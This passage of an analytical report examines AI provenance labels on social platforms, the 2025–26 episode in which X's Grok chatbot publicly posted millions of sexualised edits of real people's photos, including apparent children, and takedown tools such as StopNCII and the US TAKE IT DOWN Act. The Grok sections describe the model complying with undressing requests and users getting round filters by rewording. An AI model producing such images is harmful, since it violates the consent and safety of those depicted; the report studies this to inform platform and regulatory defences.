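Labelling rates are trending upwards, though the tests used different tools and platforms. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in March and 14 of 17 files in September. The choice of files may explain some of that difference, but it is large enough to suggest that Instagram improved. In September, TikTok labelled 10 of 17 files, X labelled 7 of 17 and YouTube labelled 5 of 8.

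Many of the failures seem to come from incompatibility. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, said that Meta's generator recorded its use of AI in a metadata field that Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube apparently did not. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but missed Google's, although both companies used C2PA. A platform may also read the metadata without showing a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

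In the September test, all four platforms labeled Google's Gemini files. Instagram and X also labeled OpenAI's files, but TikTok and YouTube did not. The OpenAI video was a Sora 2 clip made with the developer version three days before that version was due to close. By then, such clips carried C2PA metadata but no SynthID watermark. YouTube had been the only platform to flag a Sora video in 2025, but it missed this one. Each test used only one clip, so the results are weak evidence of which platform is better, but they show that the same company's mark can work on one platform and fail on another.

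Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts, where the platforms allowed it, and checked them again. Most of the metadata was gone, but marks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could detect had generally survived. Only TikTok consistently added a signed record of its own AI label to the files.

The 61% figure is likely too optimistic for an incident because the testers uploaded files straight from the generator. A viral fake has usually been downloaded from another platform first, and by then its metadata is probably gone. The same researchers also annotated 500 existing posts. They found 43 deepfakes among those collected through keywords such as "flood" and "war", only 14 of which had a platform label. The deepfakes in their sample had a median of 160,000 views.

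### What a platform could do with a readable mark

The simplest use is to label the video automatically as AI-generated. The platform doesn't first need to decide whether it is harmful, so the label can appear before anyone watches the video. This would have helped with the fake report of Catherine Connolly's withdrawal. It would have helped King's family much less, because they objected to the insult rather than the risk that people would believe he had robbed a shop.

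A mark could also provide some of the traceback that social networks lack. If several users report a Sora video on TikTok, TikTok could read OpenAI's name in the credentials and send the file to OpenAI, which could look for the account and prompt behind it and then block similar requests. If the mark is still there, this takes two steps no matter how many platforms the video has passed through. TikTok would not need to learn who made the video. But OpenAI's later visible watermark showed the creator's name to every viewer, which could expose someone who had satirized a violent group.

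Matching a file to a specific known video is harder. In principle, a provider could give each output a unique number, and platforms could block every file carrying the number of a known harmful video. Signed metadata can hold such a number but is usually lost when a file moves between platforms. A hidden watermark is more likely to remain, but OpenAI has publicly described SynthID only as a way to tell whether its tools made a file, not which output it is. For now, platforms would still need perceptual hashes to find copies.

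When OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr., it could have searched its stored videos for him, fingerprinted the offensive ones and offered the fingerprints to other platforms. That would have been the nearest thing to a recall, and it would have covered unlabelled copies that no platform had yet found. There is no public record of OpenAI doing this. Platforms would also have had to agree to remove videos for disrespecting a dead public figure, and many would probably have refused.

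### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a way that software can read. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to those already on the market before August since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). The September test therefore fell within the grace period for older tools, and on OpenAI's schedule Sora closed before the duty applied to it.

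A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply with the law. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that the code calls for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata. The European Commission (2026) listed Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show by other means that their marks are adequate.

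Since 2 August, organisations and professionals who make deepfakes with AI have also had to disclose this visibly. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, probably including most of those who posted the King videos.

Platforms have a looser obligation than providers. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the act lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not directly require them. Election guidelines from 2024 recommend using such labels and keeping them when users reshare the content. EU law now requires providers to mark their content, but has no equally clear rule that platforms must read the marks. The law seems weaker where it is needed more, because platforms lose the marks more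 often than providers omit them.

California is closing part of this gap with AB 853, a law the governor signed in October 2025. It requires large platforms to make provenance information "conspicuously available", in the words quoted by The Washington Post. The newspaper expected the requirement to begin in 2026, but the enacted law sets 1 January 2027 for platforms.

### Unmarked fakes and mislabelled footage

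Marks can only identify output from tools that add them. *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes the practice as limited but growing, and most common for image models. In the September test, 15 of 17 files had marks that software could read, but the researchers had chosen popular commercial tools. Someone planning to deceive voters can pick a tool that adds no marks, or run an open model with the marking switched off. In an incident, marks are therefore most useful for identifying output from people who made little effort to hide its origin, such as users whose jokes spread out of context. The King videos suggest that such people are common.

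Some platforms have begun to detect AI videos without relying on watermarks or metadata. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and in September it labelled a video from the generator Luma that had only a visible watermark. This kind of detection can catch files that have lost their metadata, but is more likely to mistake a real recording for a fake. YouTube lets creators remove labels that its detector applied, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

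*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two services, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal a wrong AI label on their own work. During an attack or a flood, a false label on a witness's video could lead people to dismiss a real warning, and an appeal would probably take longer than the emergency.

Even a correctly read mark can mislead. If a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a real picture of a protest, the file may carry a mark from that tool although the protest took place. *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026) stresses that authentic content is not necessarily factually correct. An unaltered video of last year's flood has an accurate history but is still misleading when someone posts it as today's.

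Labelling errors are also hard for outsiders to count. Rijsbosch and colleagues found five posts that had a platform's AI label but in which annotators saw no clear sign of AI, even after long inspection. The posts may have been excellent fakes or real recordings with the wrong label.

As labels become more common, viewers may be more likely to mistake an unlabelled fake for a real video. OpenAI's public checking tool avoids this mistake by giving no verdict when it finds no mark, but people scrolling through a feed aren't warned that a missing label is inconclusive.

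## Grok's sexualised images on X, December 2025 to 2026

Around New Year 2026, X users asked the chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. Elon Musk's AI company xAI made Grok and also owned X. One corporate group controlled the model, the account that published the images and the platform that carried them, so it could act without first warning or persuading another company.

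### From launch to restriction

Grok has its own account on X. A user could mention the account under anyone's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture as a public reply.

- August 2025: xAI introduces a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's website. On X, requests to undress people increase during December, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by a European non-profit group.
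- Monday 29 December: X gives users a new feature for altering real photographs, as The Independent reported.
- Wednesday 31 December: Musk posts a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the explosion of interest to this day.
- Friday 2 January: requests peak. French authorities open an investigation.
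- Saturday 3 January: Musk warns that anyone who makes illegal content with Grok will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it.
- Thursday 8 or Friday 9 January: X limits image creation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Reports differ on the date, probably because of the time difference between the US and Europe.
- Wednesday 14 January: X announces that the account will no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Gilmour (2026), in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*.

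The first restriction came ten or eleven days after the launch, and the second came after 16.

It is hard to tell when anyone at xAI first knew about the images. Under 28 December, AI Forensics lists an apology from the Grok account for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes another post from the account about "lapses in safeguards" and urgent repairs. But the chatbot writes the account's replies, so neither post proves that an employee had read a complaint or begun a repair. Musk's warning of 3 January is better evidence, because he is unlikely to have threatened users over illegal content without knowing that some were making it.

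### Two estimates of the scale

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. The group's table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* scales these numbers up to 3,002,712 and 23,338, which implies a total of about 4.62 million images:

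```
all sexualised images:    12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million = about 3.0 million
appearing to show children:  101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million = about 23,300
```

Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. The larger figure is based on almost 13,000 hits, so sampling error shifts it by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is less precise because it is based on 101 hits. Even if the software classified every picture correctly, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by the usual formula for sampling error.

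Conger and colleagues reported a lower figure in The New York Times. They estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, of the more than 4.4 million images Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. The total came from an analytics company that collects posts on X. To estimate the share, they ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, and people checked a selection of the results.

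*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an earlier study published by AI Forensics, covers the days before and just after the launch. It doesn't estimate a total, but its percentages help explain the gap between the other two studies' estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Images examined | What it counts | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear, swimwear or similar | 65% | 3.0 million |
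| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% | None |

The different periods explain little of the gap between the two estimates, since applying CCDH's share to the newspaper's 4.4 million images still gives almost 2.9 million. Counting only women explains more of it. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's sample, and if the same was true of CCDH's sexualised images, about 2.3 million showed women. The remaining difference of about half a million probably comes from how each defined a sexualised image. CCDH counted all swimwear, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains, while the newspaper described its estimate as conservative.

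The two figures are therefore more consistent than they seem. They also fit Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026), which reported thousands of undressings an hour at the peak, since 1.8 million images in nine days averages about 8,300 an hour. The agreement is useful because X might well dispute CCDH's neutrality. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January.

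By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work to make than images, but no such forum had the audience of a large social network.

### What the estimates leave open about consent

Neither estimate shows how many of the people in the images had agreed to them. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total combines altered photographs of real people with images of fictional people generated from text descriptions. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count as sexualised under CCDH's definition, even though he didn't object to it. Conger and colleagues' software also classified only what was in the picture.

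The requests are better evidence about consent. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95% were replies to other posts. In 97.5% of those replies, the person asking hadn't written the original post, so about 93% of all the mentions were replies to someone else's post. People rarely get a stranger's permission in a reply, but 93% isn't the share of images made without consent, because many of the mentions were ordinary questions to the chatbot, and a fan might have asked for an edit of a footballer's photograph that another fan had posted.

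Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as to appear as a ballerina. Strangers then asked for a tiny bikini, an SS uniform or something far more explicit, and Grok complied. One woman who found a sexualised picture of herself on 5 January demanded its removal and wrote that she had not given permission.

Consent is irrelevant when images show children, but CCDH's estimate of 23,000 images is often misread. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH estimated how many sexualised images appeared to show children, in a category that includes swimwear. Nobody has published a legal assessment of each picture in the sample. Many may still be illegal, and even Bouchaud's smaller count of 30 images of girls and young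 women in minimal attire included very young children.

### What was still online a week later

On 15 January CCDH rechecked the 101 sampled images that appeared to show children. Gilmour reported that 29 were still in public posts on X. The sample ended on 8 January, so each had been up for at least a week. If the same share of CCDH's estimated total of such images was still up, that would be about 6,700 images. One of the 29 began as a selfie a girl took before school, which a user had asked Grok to turn into a picture of her in a bikini.

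The other 72 were gone, but it is unclear whether X deleted them or the people who had requested them did. Engadget added that after a post had disappeared, anyone with the picture's direct web address could still open it, so X had apparently not deleted the file.

There is no comparable figure for images of adults. On 2 January Bouchaud found most of the content from the previous week still available.

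X was unusually well placed to find and remove the images because a single account, which it controlled, had posted all the originals. In the Swift case, it had to look for copies among posts from any number of accounts. X could have listed everything the Grok account had posted since 29 December, run a classifier over the list and hidden every doubtful image until someone had checked it. Three reporters outside the company used two AI models to classify half a million of the images.

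### Too many new images for fingerprints

X already had systems for matching fingerprints. AI Forensics found in X's 2025 risk report that it checked uploads against known child abuse material and had connected to StopNCII, the service for adults' intimate images that it was still considering in early 2024. (X had left GIFCT in 2025, but that made no difference here because GIFCT's database is for terrorist content.)

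But matching only works on known pictures, and Grok posted an average of 490,000 new ones a day between 31 December and 8 January. That daily average is more than the total number of distinct items in GIFCT's database at the end of 2025. A woman who fingerprinted one fake of herself could stop people from re-uploading it to X and other participating services, but she couldn't stop the next reply under her photograph from producing a new one. The same limit applies to the measures against intimate images that Ofcom (2026) told companies in September to have ready within weeks.

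Fingerprinting her original photograph would not have solved the problem either. As with the influencers' stolen clips, the fingerprint would also have matched the genuine picture.

### What a fix at the model could have done

A filter on requests would have been quick to build. *Grok'd*, a rapid analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examined 1,625 requests for edited images from a single hour on 7 January. More than half contained similar or repeated phrases whose only purpose was to undress or degrade someone. Many were nearly identical, as if users had copied them from one another. CIR argued that X could block these phrases with little effect on people requesting other kinds of edits.

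The true share of repetitive requests was probably lower, since CIR found its sample by searching for keywords. Users also adapt, and on 9 January CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two tricks that people were using to create child abuse material with Grok. A second filter that inspects the finished picture would catch some of the resulting images, because it doesn't depend on how the user worded the request.

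The surest fix was to disable photo editing until both filters were ready. Users would have missed some harmless fun for a few days, which is a much smaller loss than a weekend without search results for Taylor Swift.

The newspaper's estimate works out at 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, Grok would have posted about a million in the five days between Musk's warning and the paid-only limit. By this rough calculation, a phrase filter that stopped half the requests would have prevented half a million, provided users didn't find other words. Switching the feature off on 3 January would have prevented nearly all of them on X.

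### Which restriction coincided with a fall

Researchers and reporters measured two different falls, one in the number of images and one in the proportion that were sexualised.

The number of images fell after X limited the feature to subscribers. Conger and colleagues called the drop significant but gave no figure. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate, the total would have dropped by nearly four fifths. Some of the drop may have been due to fading interest.

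The proportion is better documented. In AI Forensics' samples, about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire between 25 December and 1 January, but fewer than 10% did on 13 and 14 January. The paid-only limit can't easily explain this drop, unless subscribers were much less likely than other users to request such images. AI Forensics concluded that X had introduced some safeguards, which seems right.

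The proportion had already fallen, though, by the day X announced the wider restrictions. The company had most likely begun filtering requests before telling anyone, but without daily figures it is impossible to say on which day the proportion fell or which change caused it. The paid-only limit coincided with a fall in volume, and some unannounced change to the model or its filters probably reduced the proportion.

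X could publish daily counts of requests, refusals and posted images for January 2026. These would show how well each restriction worked and help other companies decide whether to start by putting a feature behind a paywall, filtering it or turning it off.

CIR pointed out that the paywall might also have helped because people who have given a company their billing details are easier to identify and find it harder to return after a ban. But according to Indicator, X kept selling the ability to digitally undress strangers for several days, and regulators were unimpressed.

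### The app and the website

These restrictions applied to the Grok account on X. Users could also make pictures in private on Grok's separate app and website. CIR found that after the paid-only limit, the website still worked without a login, a payment card or a proper age check. A CIR employee uploaded a childhood photograph of themselves and got back a picture of that child in a bikini.

On 20 January AI Forensics could still use Grok to produce sexualised images of individuals. Two days later Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account on X mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, while the Grok app and website continued to generate sexual content. Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over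 illegal hate content* (2026). The article did not date the test.

AI Forensics also analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of which contained nudity or sexual activity and were more explicit than the pictures on X. It is hard to tell from this sample how typical such conversations were, and no outsider knows how many images people made on the website. Some users probably moved there after X closed the public route, so the measured fall on X overstates the fall in total production.

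Still, moving abuse out of public view has some value. On X, the fakes appeared under victims' own posts, where their friends and followers would see them, and each fake showed other users how to make another. A private image can also do serious harm, particularly if the person who made it sends it to the victim's classmates.

### X and xAI's account

X said it took action against illegal content, suspended the accounts responsible and worked with the police. In its mid-January statement, it declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. It blamed the users who made the requests. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot repeated Musk's warning that prompting Grok for illegal content would have the same consequences as uploading it. xAI's terms make users responsible for what they generate.

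Users who ask Grok to remove a stranger's clothes from an image know what they are doing, and punishing them may deter others. CIR found that a few prolific users accounted for a substantial part of the abuse. X also restricted the tool within two weeks, and the evidence suggests that the restrictions worked on Grok's public account.

Comparing these images to uploads leaves out the company's role. When someone uploads a fake image, X only hosts it, but here xAI's model made the image and an account run by the company published it. AI Forensics stressed that plain requests were enough to get these images, without any need to trick the system. X would also have to enforce a threat of suspension one account at a time, while a filter applies to every user at once.

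The company had reasons to hesitate, though not all of them were good. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the platform's history, without mentioning the images. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If that is right, the team that should have built the filters in the first days of January may have been too small to do so. Neither company answered Conger and colleagues' request for comment.

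### National blocks and the app stores

Indonesia and Malaysia had both blocked Grok by 12 January, according to AI Forensics. A country can block a service quickly and without the company's cooperation, but the block affects only people in that country. Users elsewhere could still use Grok to alter a photograph of an Indonesian woman. CIR found at least a rough location for 16 of the 20 most prolific users in its data. At least four were in the United States, one was in Indonesia and none was in Malaysia.

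The blocks may have mattered more as pressure on X, which announced its wider restrictions two days later. But Ofcom, California's attorney general and several other authorities were also pressing the company that week, so nobody can say whose pressure led to the restrictions.

Apple and Google had more leverage than either government. Both distributed the Grok and X apps, had rules against apps of this kind, and had removed similar "nudifying" apps from smaller developers. A coalition of 28 women's groups and other campaigning organisations wrote an open letter asking them to act. Engadget reported on 22 January that neither company had removed either app or answered its questions.

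Removing X and Grok from the app stores would not have deleted the apps from people's phones or closed the website. The threat of removal might still have been enough, like the FCC's threat to have Lingo cut off. But the app stores had only their own rules to rely on, and they may have been reluctant to use them against a company as large as Musk's. They also had an argument for not removing X, which carries a great deal of lawful speech, though that argument is much weaker for the separate Grok app.

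In December 2026, almost eleven months after the open letter, the European Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta on how they stop apps for non-consensual sexualised images from spreading, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026).

### The European Commission's case

On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and on 26 January it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes two questions about Grok: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into the platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before introducing features that would greatly change those risks.

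The second question applies to this incident because a report before the launch could have prompted the filters that X added afterwards. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". AI Forensics noted that X mentioned generative AI as a significant source of risk without naming its own chatbot.

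X could argue that Grok is a different company's product, but Vergnolle rejects this because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed. This is hard to dispute for the account that posted replies on X. It is less obvious for the separate website, which AI Forensics in January considered outside the act.

The Commission had not decided the case when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. X is fighting a €120 million fine in court, but that fine is for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The US government supports X in that dispute, which suggests it would also oppose a penalty over Grok.

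### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January, before either restriction, and opened an investigation a week later, which is fast for a regulator. It is investigating whether X assessed the risk of illegal images, took proportionate steps to keep users from seeing them, and removed them swiftly once it knew about them.

Ofcom could not investigate Grok's developer over how the standalone Grok app created illegal images. In a statement of 3 February, Ofcom explained that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with one another, searches several websites or databases, or can generate pornography. When someone privately asks the app to undress a colleague, no other user sees the result and the chatbot need not search for anything.

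Ofcom's finding was slightly narrower than the summary in Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, which says that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had broken the rule that services publishing pornography must check users' ages. Age checks might keep children from using the tool, but they don't protect children who appear in other people's photographs.

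From 6 February, it was a crime in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. Because of this gap, a user could be prosecuted for a request to Grok's app, while the regulator had no power over the company whose model fulfilled it. The UK's data protection regulator had opened a separate investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It could examine the model's safeguards because its powers cover the use of personal data, which includes photographs.

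Ofcom planned to use its own accounts and devices to test X and the Grok account in February and March. On 14 October it narrowed the case. It had found that unverified accounts could still see some pornography behind X's age gates, and X fixed this immediately. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the fault appeared only under specific conditions and was not directly connected to the reports about Grok that had started the case.

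Because of that fix, Ofcom stopped examining X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had met them. The case still covered X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse of adults and child abuse material, and the related rules on complaints. Narrowing the case makes sense if it brings a decision sooner. The case had already taken 275 days, while the flood of images on X lasted less than three weeks.

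If Ofcom provisionally finds a breach, X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases a court can order internet providers to block the site, but Ofcom says the bar is high. It promised another update before the end of 2026 and had not announced a provisional finding by early December.

### A rule for the model itself

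Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

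The ban applies to the product, so it should cover Grok's app and website as well as its account on X. It also requires safeguards before launch, whereas X added most of its safeguards after the images had spread. The ban's effect will depend largely on which safeguards count as adequate. A filter that refuses the word "bikini" but accepts "one-piece swimsuit" would be a useful early test, although the law may not cover some of these pictures because it focuses more narrowly on intimate body parts and explicit acts.

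Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones against X. The new rule does close a gap, because the Digital Services Act was written for platforms and Grok's website is not clearly a platform. National authorities have to enforce the rule, but The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so.

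## Shared fingerprints and 48-hour removal for intimate images

Safeguards on an AI model don't affect pictures that already exist. Someone who finds a sexual fake of herself online can send a fingerprint of the picture to several companies at once. Since May 2026, US law has also let her demand that platforms remove the picture within 48 hours.

### One request through StopNCII

Suppose a 26-year-old nurse learns that a former colleague has turned her holiday photograph into a nude picture and posted it on Instagram. She saves a copy. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, the service accepts AI-made pictures as long as they are nude or sexual, show the person submitting them, and show that person as an adult. The process, also outlined in *How StopNCII.org Works*, goes like this:

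1. She selects the picture on StopNCII's website, and software on her own phone computes the fingerprint. The picture never leaves the phone.
2. StopNCII stores the fingerprint and gives her a case number, which she needs to keep together with a PIN. If she loses them, nobody can recover them, and she can no longer check or withdraw her case.
3. StopNCII sends the fingerprint to the participating companies, and later to any company that joins.
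4. Each company compares the fingerprint with the pictures its users upload.
5. If one matches, the company checks the uploaded picture against its own rules and decides whether to remove it.
6. She can follow the case online, though updates may take three to five days to appear.

The fingerprint mainly protects her against future uploads, such as when somebody saves the picture and tries to post it on Reddit or TikTok. StopNCII advises her to report the existing Instagram post to the platform first.

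It is not entirely clear how often a person reviews a match. One answer in the *FAQ* describes platforms simply removing matching pictures, while others describe a review. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* describes automatic removal, or a block at upload on platforms that match in real time. Practice probably differs between companies. Review is important because StopNCII never sees the picture, so only a company that finds a match can check whether the fingerprint came from an intimate image or from a press photograph of a politician.

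StopNCII also protects videos less well than photographs. It uses the perceptual hashes PDQ and PhotoDNA for photographs, but MD5 for videos. MD5 is a cryptographic hash that matches only identical files, so a video that one platform has converted on upload may no longer match when someone posts it on another. StopNCII suggests submitting a few screenshots along with a video, which gives platforms a chance to recognise its thumbnail.

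Cropping a photograph or adding a filter can also prevent a match, and the nurse would then have to find and fingerprint the edited version separately. She can't fingerprint a picture she has heard of but doesn't have. A friend who has the picture can't submit it for her either, because StopNCII accepts fingerprints only from the person shown.

### Two million fingerprints and no removal figure

SWGfL, the British charity that runs StopNCII and developed it with Meta, published its latest figures in *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* for the service's fourth anniversary in late 2025. They show 97% more images than in 2024 and over 785,000 cases, or about two and a half images per case.

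It lists 17 participating services, including Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X, Bluesky and Microsoft's Bing, as well as adult sites such as OnlyFans and those of Pornhub's owner, Aylo. Google has said it will use the fingerprints too, but was not yet on the list.

"Protected" here means that an image's fingerprint is in the database. SWGfL did not say how many uploads matched, how many of those the companies removed or how long they took. The total of two million images can't serve as a measure of removals, because many of them may never have reached a platform. StopNCII encourages people to submit pictures that someone is only threatening to share.

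Victims still do most of the work. Meta said in the same announcement that it would soon share fingerprints of intimate images it had removed from its own apps. If it does, a takedown on Instagram could protect the nurse on other services even if she has never heard of StopNCII.

### Separate services for images of children

If the nurse were 17, or if the picture showed her at 17, StopNCII would refer her to another service. Most countries have much stricter laws on sexual images of children, and platforms don't have to consider whether she consented.

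| Service | Run by | Images it covers | Who supplies the fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| StopNCII | SWGfL | Intimate images of adults | The person shown |
| Take It Down | NCMEC, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | Intimate images of people taken before they turned 18 | The person shown, who may be an adult by now |
| IWF hash list | The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity | Child sexual abuse images and videos | IWF staff, after assessing the image |

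NCMEC's service shares its name with the US law but is independent of it. The service is available in more than 30 languages, according to NCMEC's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*.

IWF's list doesn't depend on a victim coming forward, and its staff have looked at the images, so a platform has more reason to trust a match. Classification can still be difficult. IWF's *All-time hash data* mentions close-ups, obscured pictures and "pseudo images" in which child abuse isn't clear unless the assessors have other information.

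Unlike StopNCII, IWF publishes how often its list finds a match. IWF's *Image Intercept*, a page about a matching tool for smaller companies, reports that 12,607,541 images and videos were compared with the list in 2025, with 16,339 confirmed matches, or about one in 770. These figures show that the list finds known material in practice, but not how many edited copies it missed.

### What the US law requires

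The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became law on 19 May 2025. It makes publishing non-consensual intimate images a federal crime, and it gave platforms one year to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platforms' duty. According to the FTC, this duty covers real and AI-made images on social networks, messaging services, gaming platforms and other services built around what users post.

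A request has to be valid before the clock starts. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out four elements, which in plain words are:

- a signature, on paper or electronic, from the person shown or someone authorised to act for them;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image appeared without consent;
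- contact details.

For the nurse, this means sending a link, a few sentences and her name. She doesn't need to have an account on the platform or own the copyright. The platform must then remove the picture within 48 hours at the latest, and "as soon as possible", according to ZwillGen, another law firm. A company that routinely waits until hour 47 would be taking a legal risk, particularly with a picture that is spreading fast.

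Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies", which the nurse does not have to report herself. It is unclear whether the phrase covers altered copies. A cropped copy is not identical in the ordinary sense, but a platform with perceptual hashing could find many slightly altered copies with little extra effort. It is also unclear how hard a small forum without matching software has to look.

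The law doesn't expressly require platforms to block the picture if someone uploads it again, or to warn other platforms. The FTC only advises companies to consider hashing removed images and sharing the hashes with StopNCII or NCMEC. The FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies just before the deadline, and only six of them had a service on SWGfL's list of partners. The nurse may therefore have to send the same request to several companies, each with its own form and 48-hour limit.

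### Enforcement so far

The FTC (2026) began enforcing the 48-hour removal duty on 19 May and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for people whose requests had gone 48 hours without a removal or a reply. It has not released the number of complaints it has received.

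A platform can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against a platform yet, which isn't surprising after half a year. Until it does, what counts as a violation or a reasonable effort remains untested.

The FTC sent warnings to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, telling them they seemed to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. The warnings were not formal findings, according to a template of the letter. The removal duty is poorly suited to these companies because even a perfect request form would cover only pictures on their own sites, and the tools could go on making new ones.

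The law's criminal provisions have produced a clearer result. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler was sentenced to 15 years in prison in September. His crimes included real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims, so his sentence doesn't indicate what someone would get for posting a single fake. It also doesn't show whether platforms meet their deadlines.

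### Matching and removal in the UK

Britain has combined a removal deadline with upload checks that happen before anyone complains. On 18 May 2026, one day before the US duty began, Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services check uploads against fingerprints of known intimate images. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) recommends that services use the StopNCII database or one at least as good.

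If the picture of the nurse has already been fingerprinted in the database, a platform could immediately block a British user from reposting it. Under the US law, the repost could stay up until she found it. A removal deadline is still useful for pictures that nobody has fingerprinted yet.

Ofcom's measure is part of a code of practice, so a company may meet its legal duties another way if it can show that the alternative works. Ofcom considers hash matching effective, but its announcement gives no figures for how much abuse the method prevents.

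In *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026), Ofcom expected the measure to take effect in autumn 2026, subject to Parliament, and in September it told companies to prepare. It also mentioned new British legislation that requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours, but gave no starting date, so the British equivalent of the American deadline may not yet be in force.

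### An audit of X before the new duties

The best evidence on how a platform handles such requests is from 2024, before any of these duties applied. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested X with 50 posts. They generated nude pictures of five invented women and used face recognition and reverse image search to make sure that none resembled a real person. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures.

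The researchers then posed as the women and reported the posts, 25 under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to act on valid notices. They kept the reports as similar as possible, but the copyright notices needed some extra legal wording.

| | Copyright notice | Non-consensual nudity report |
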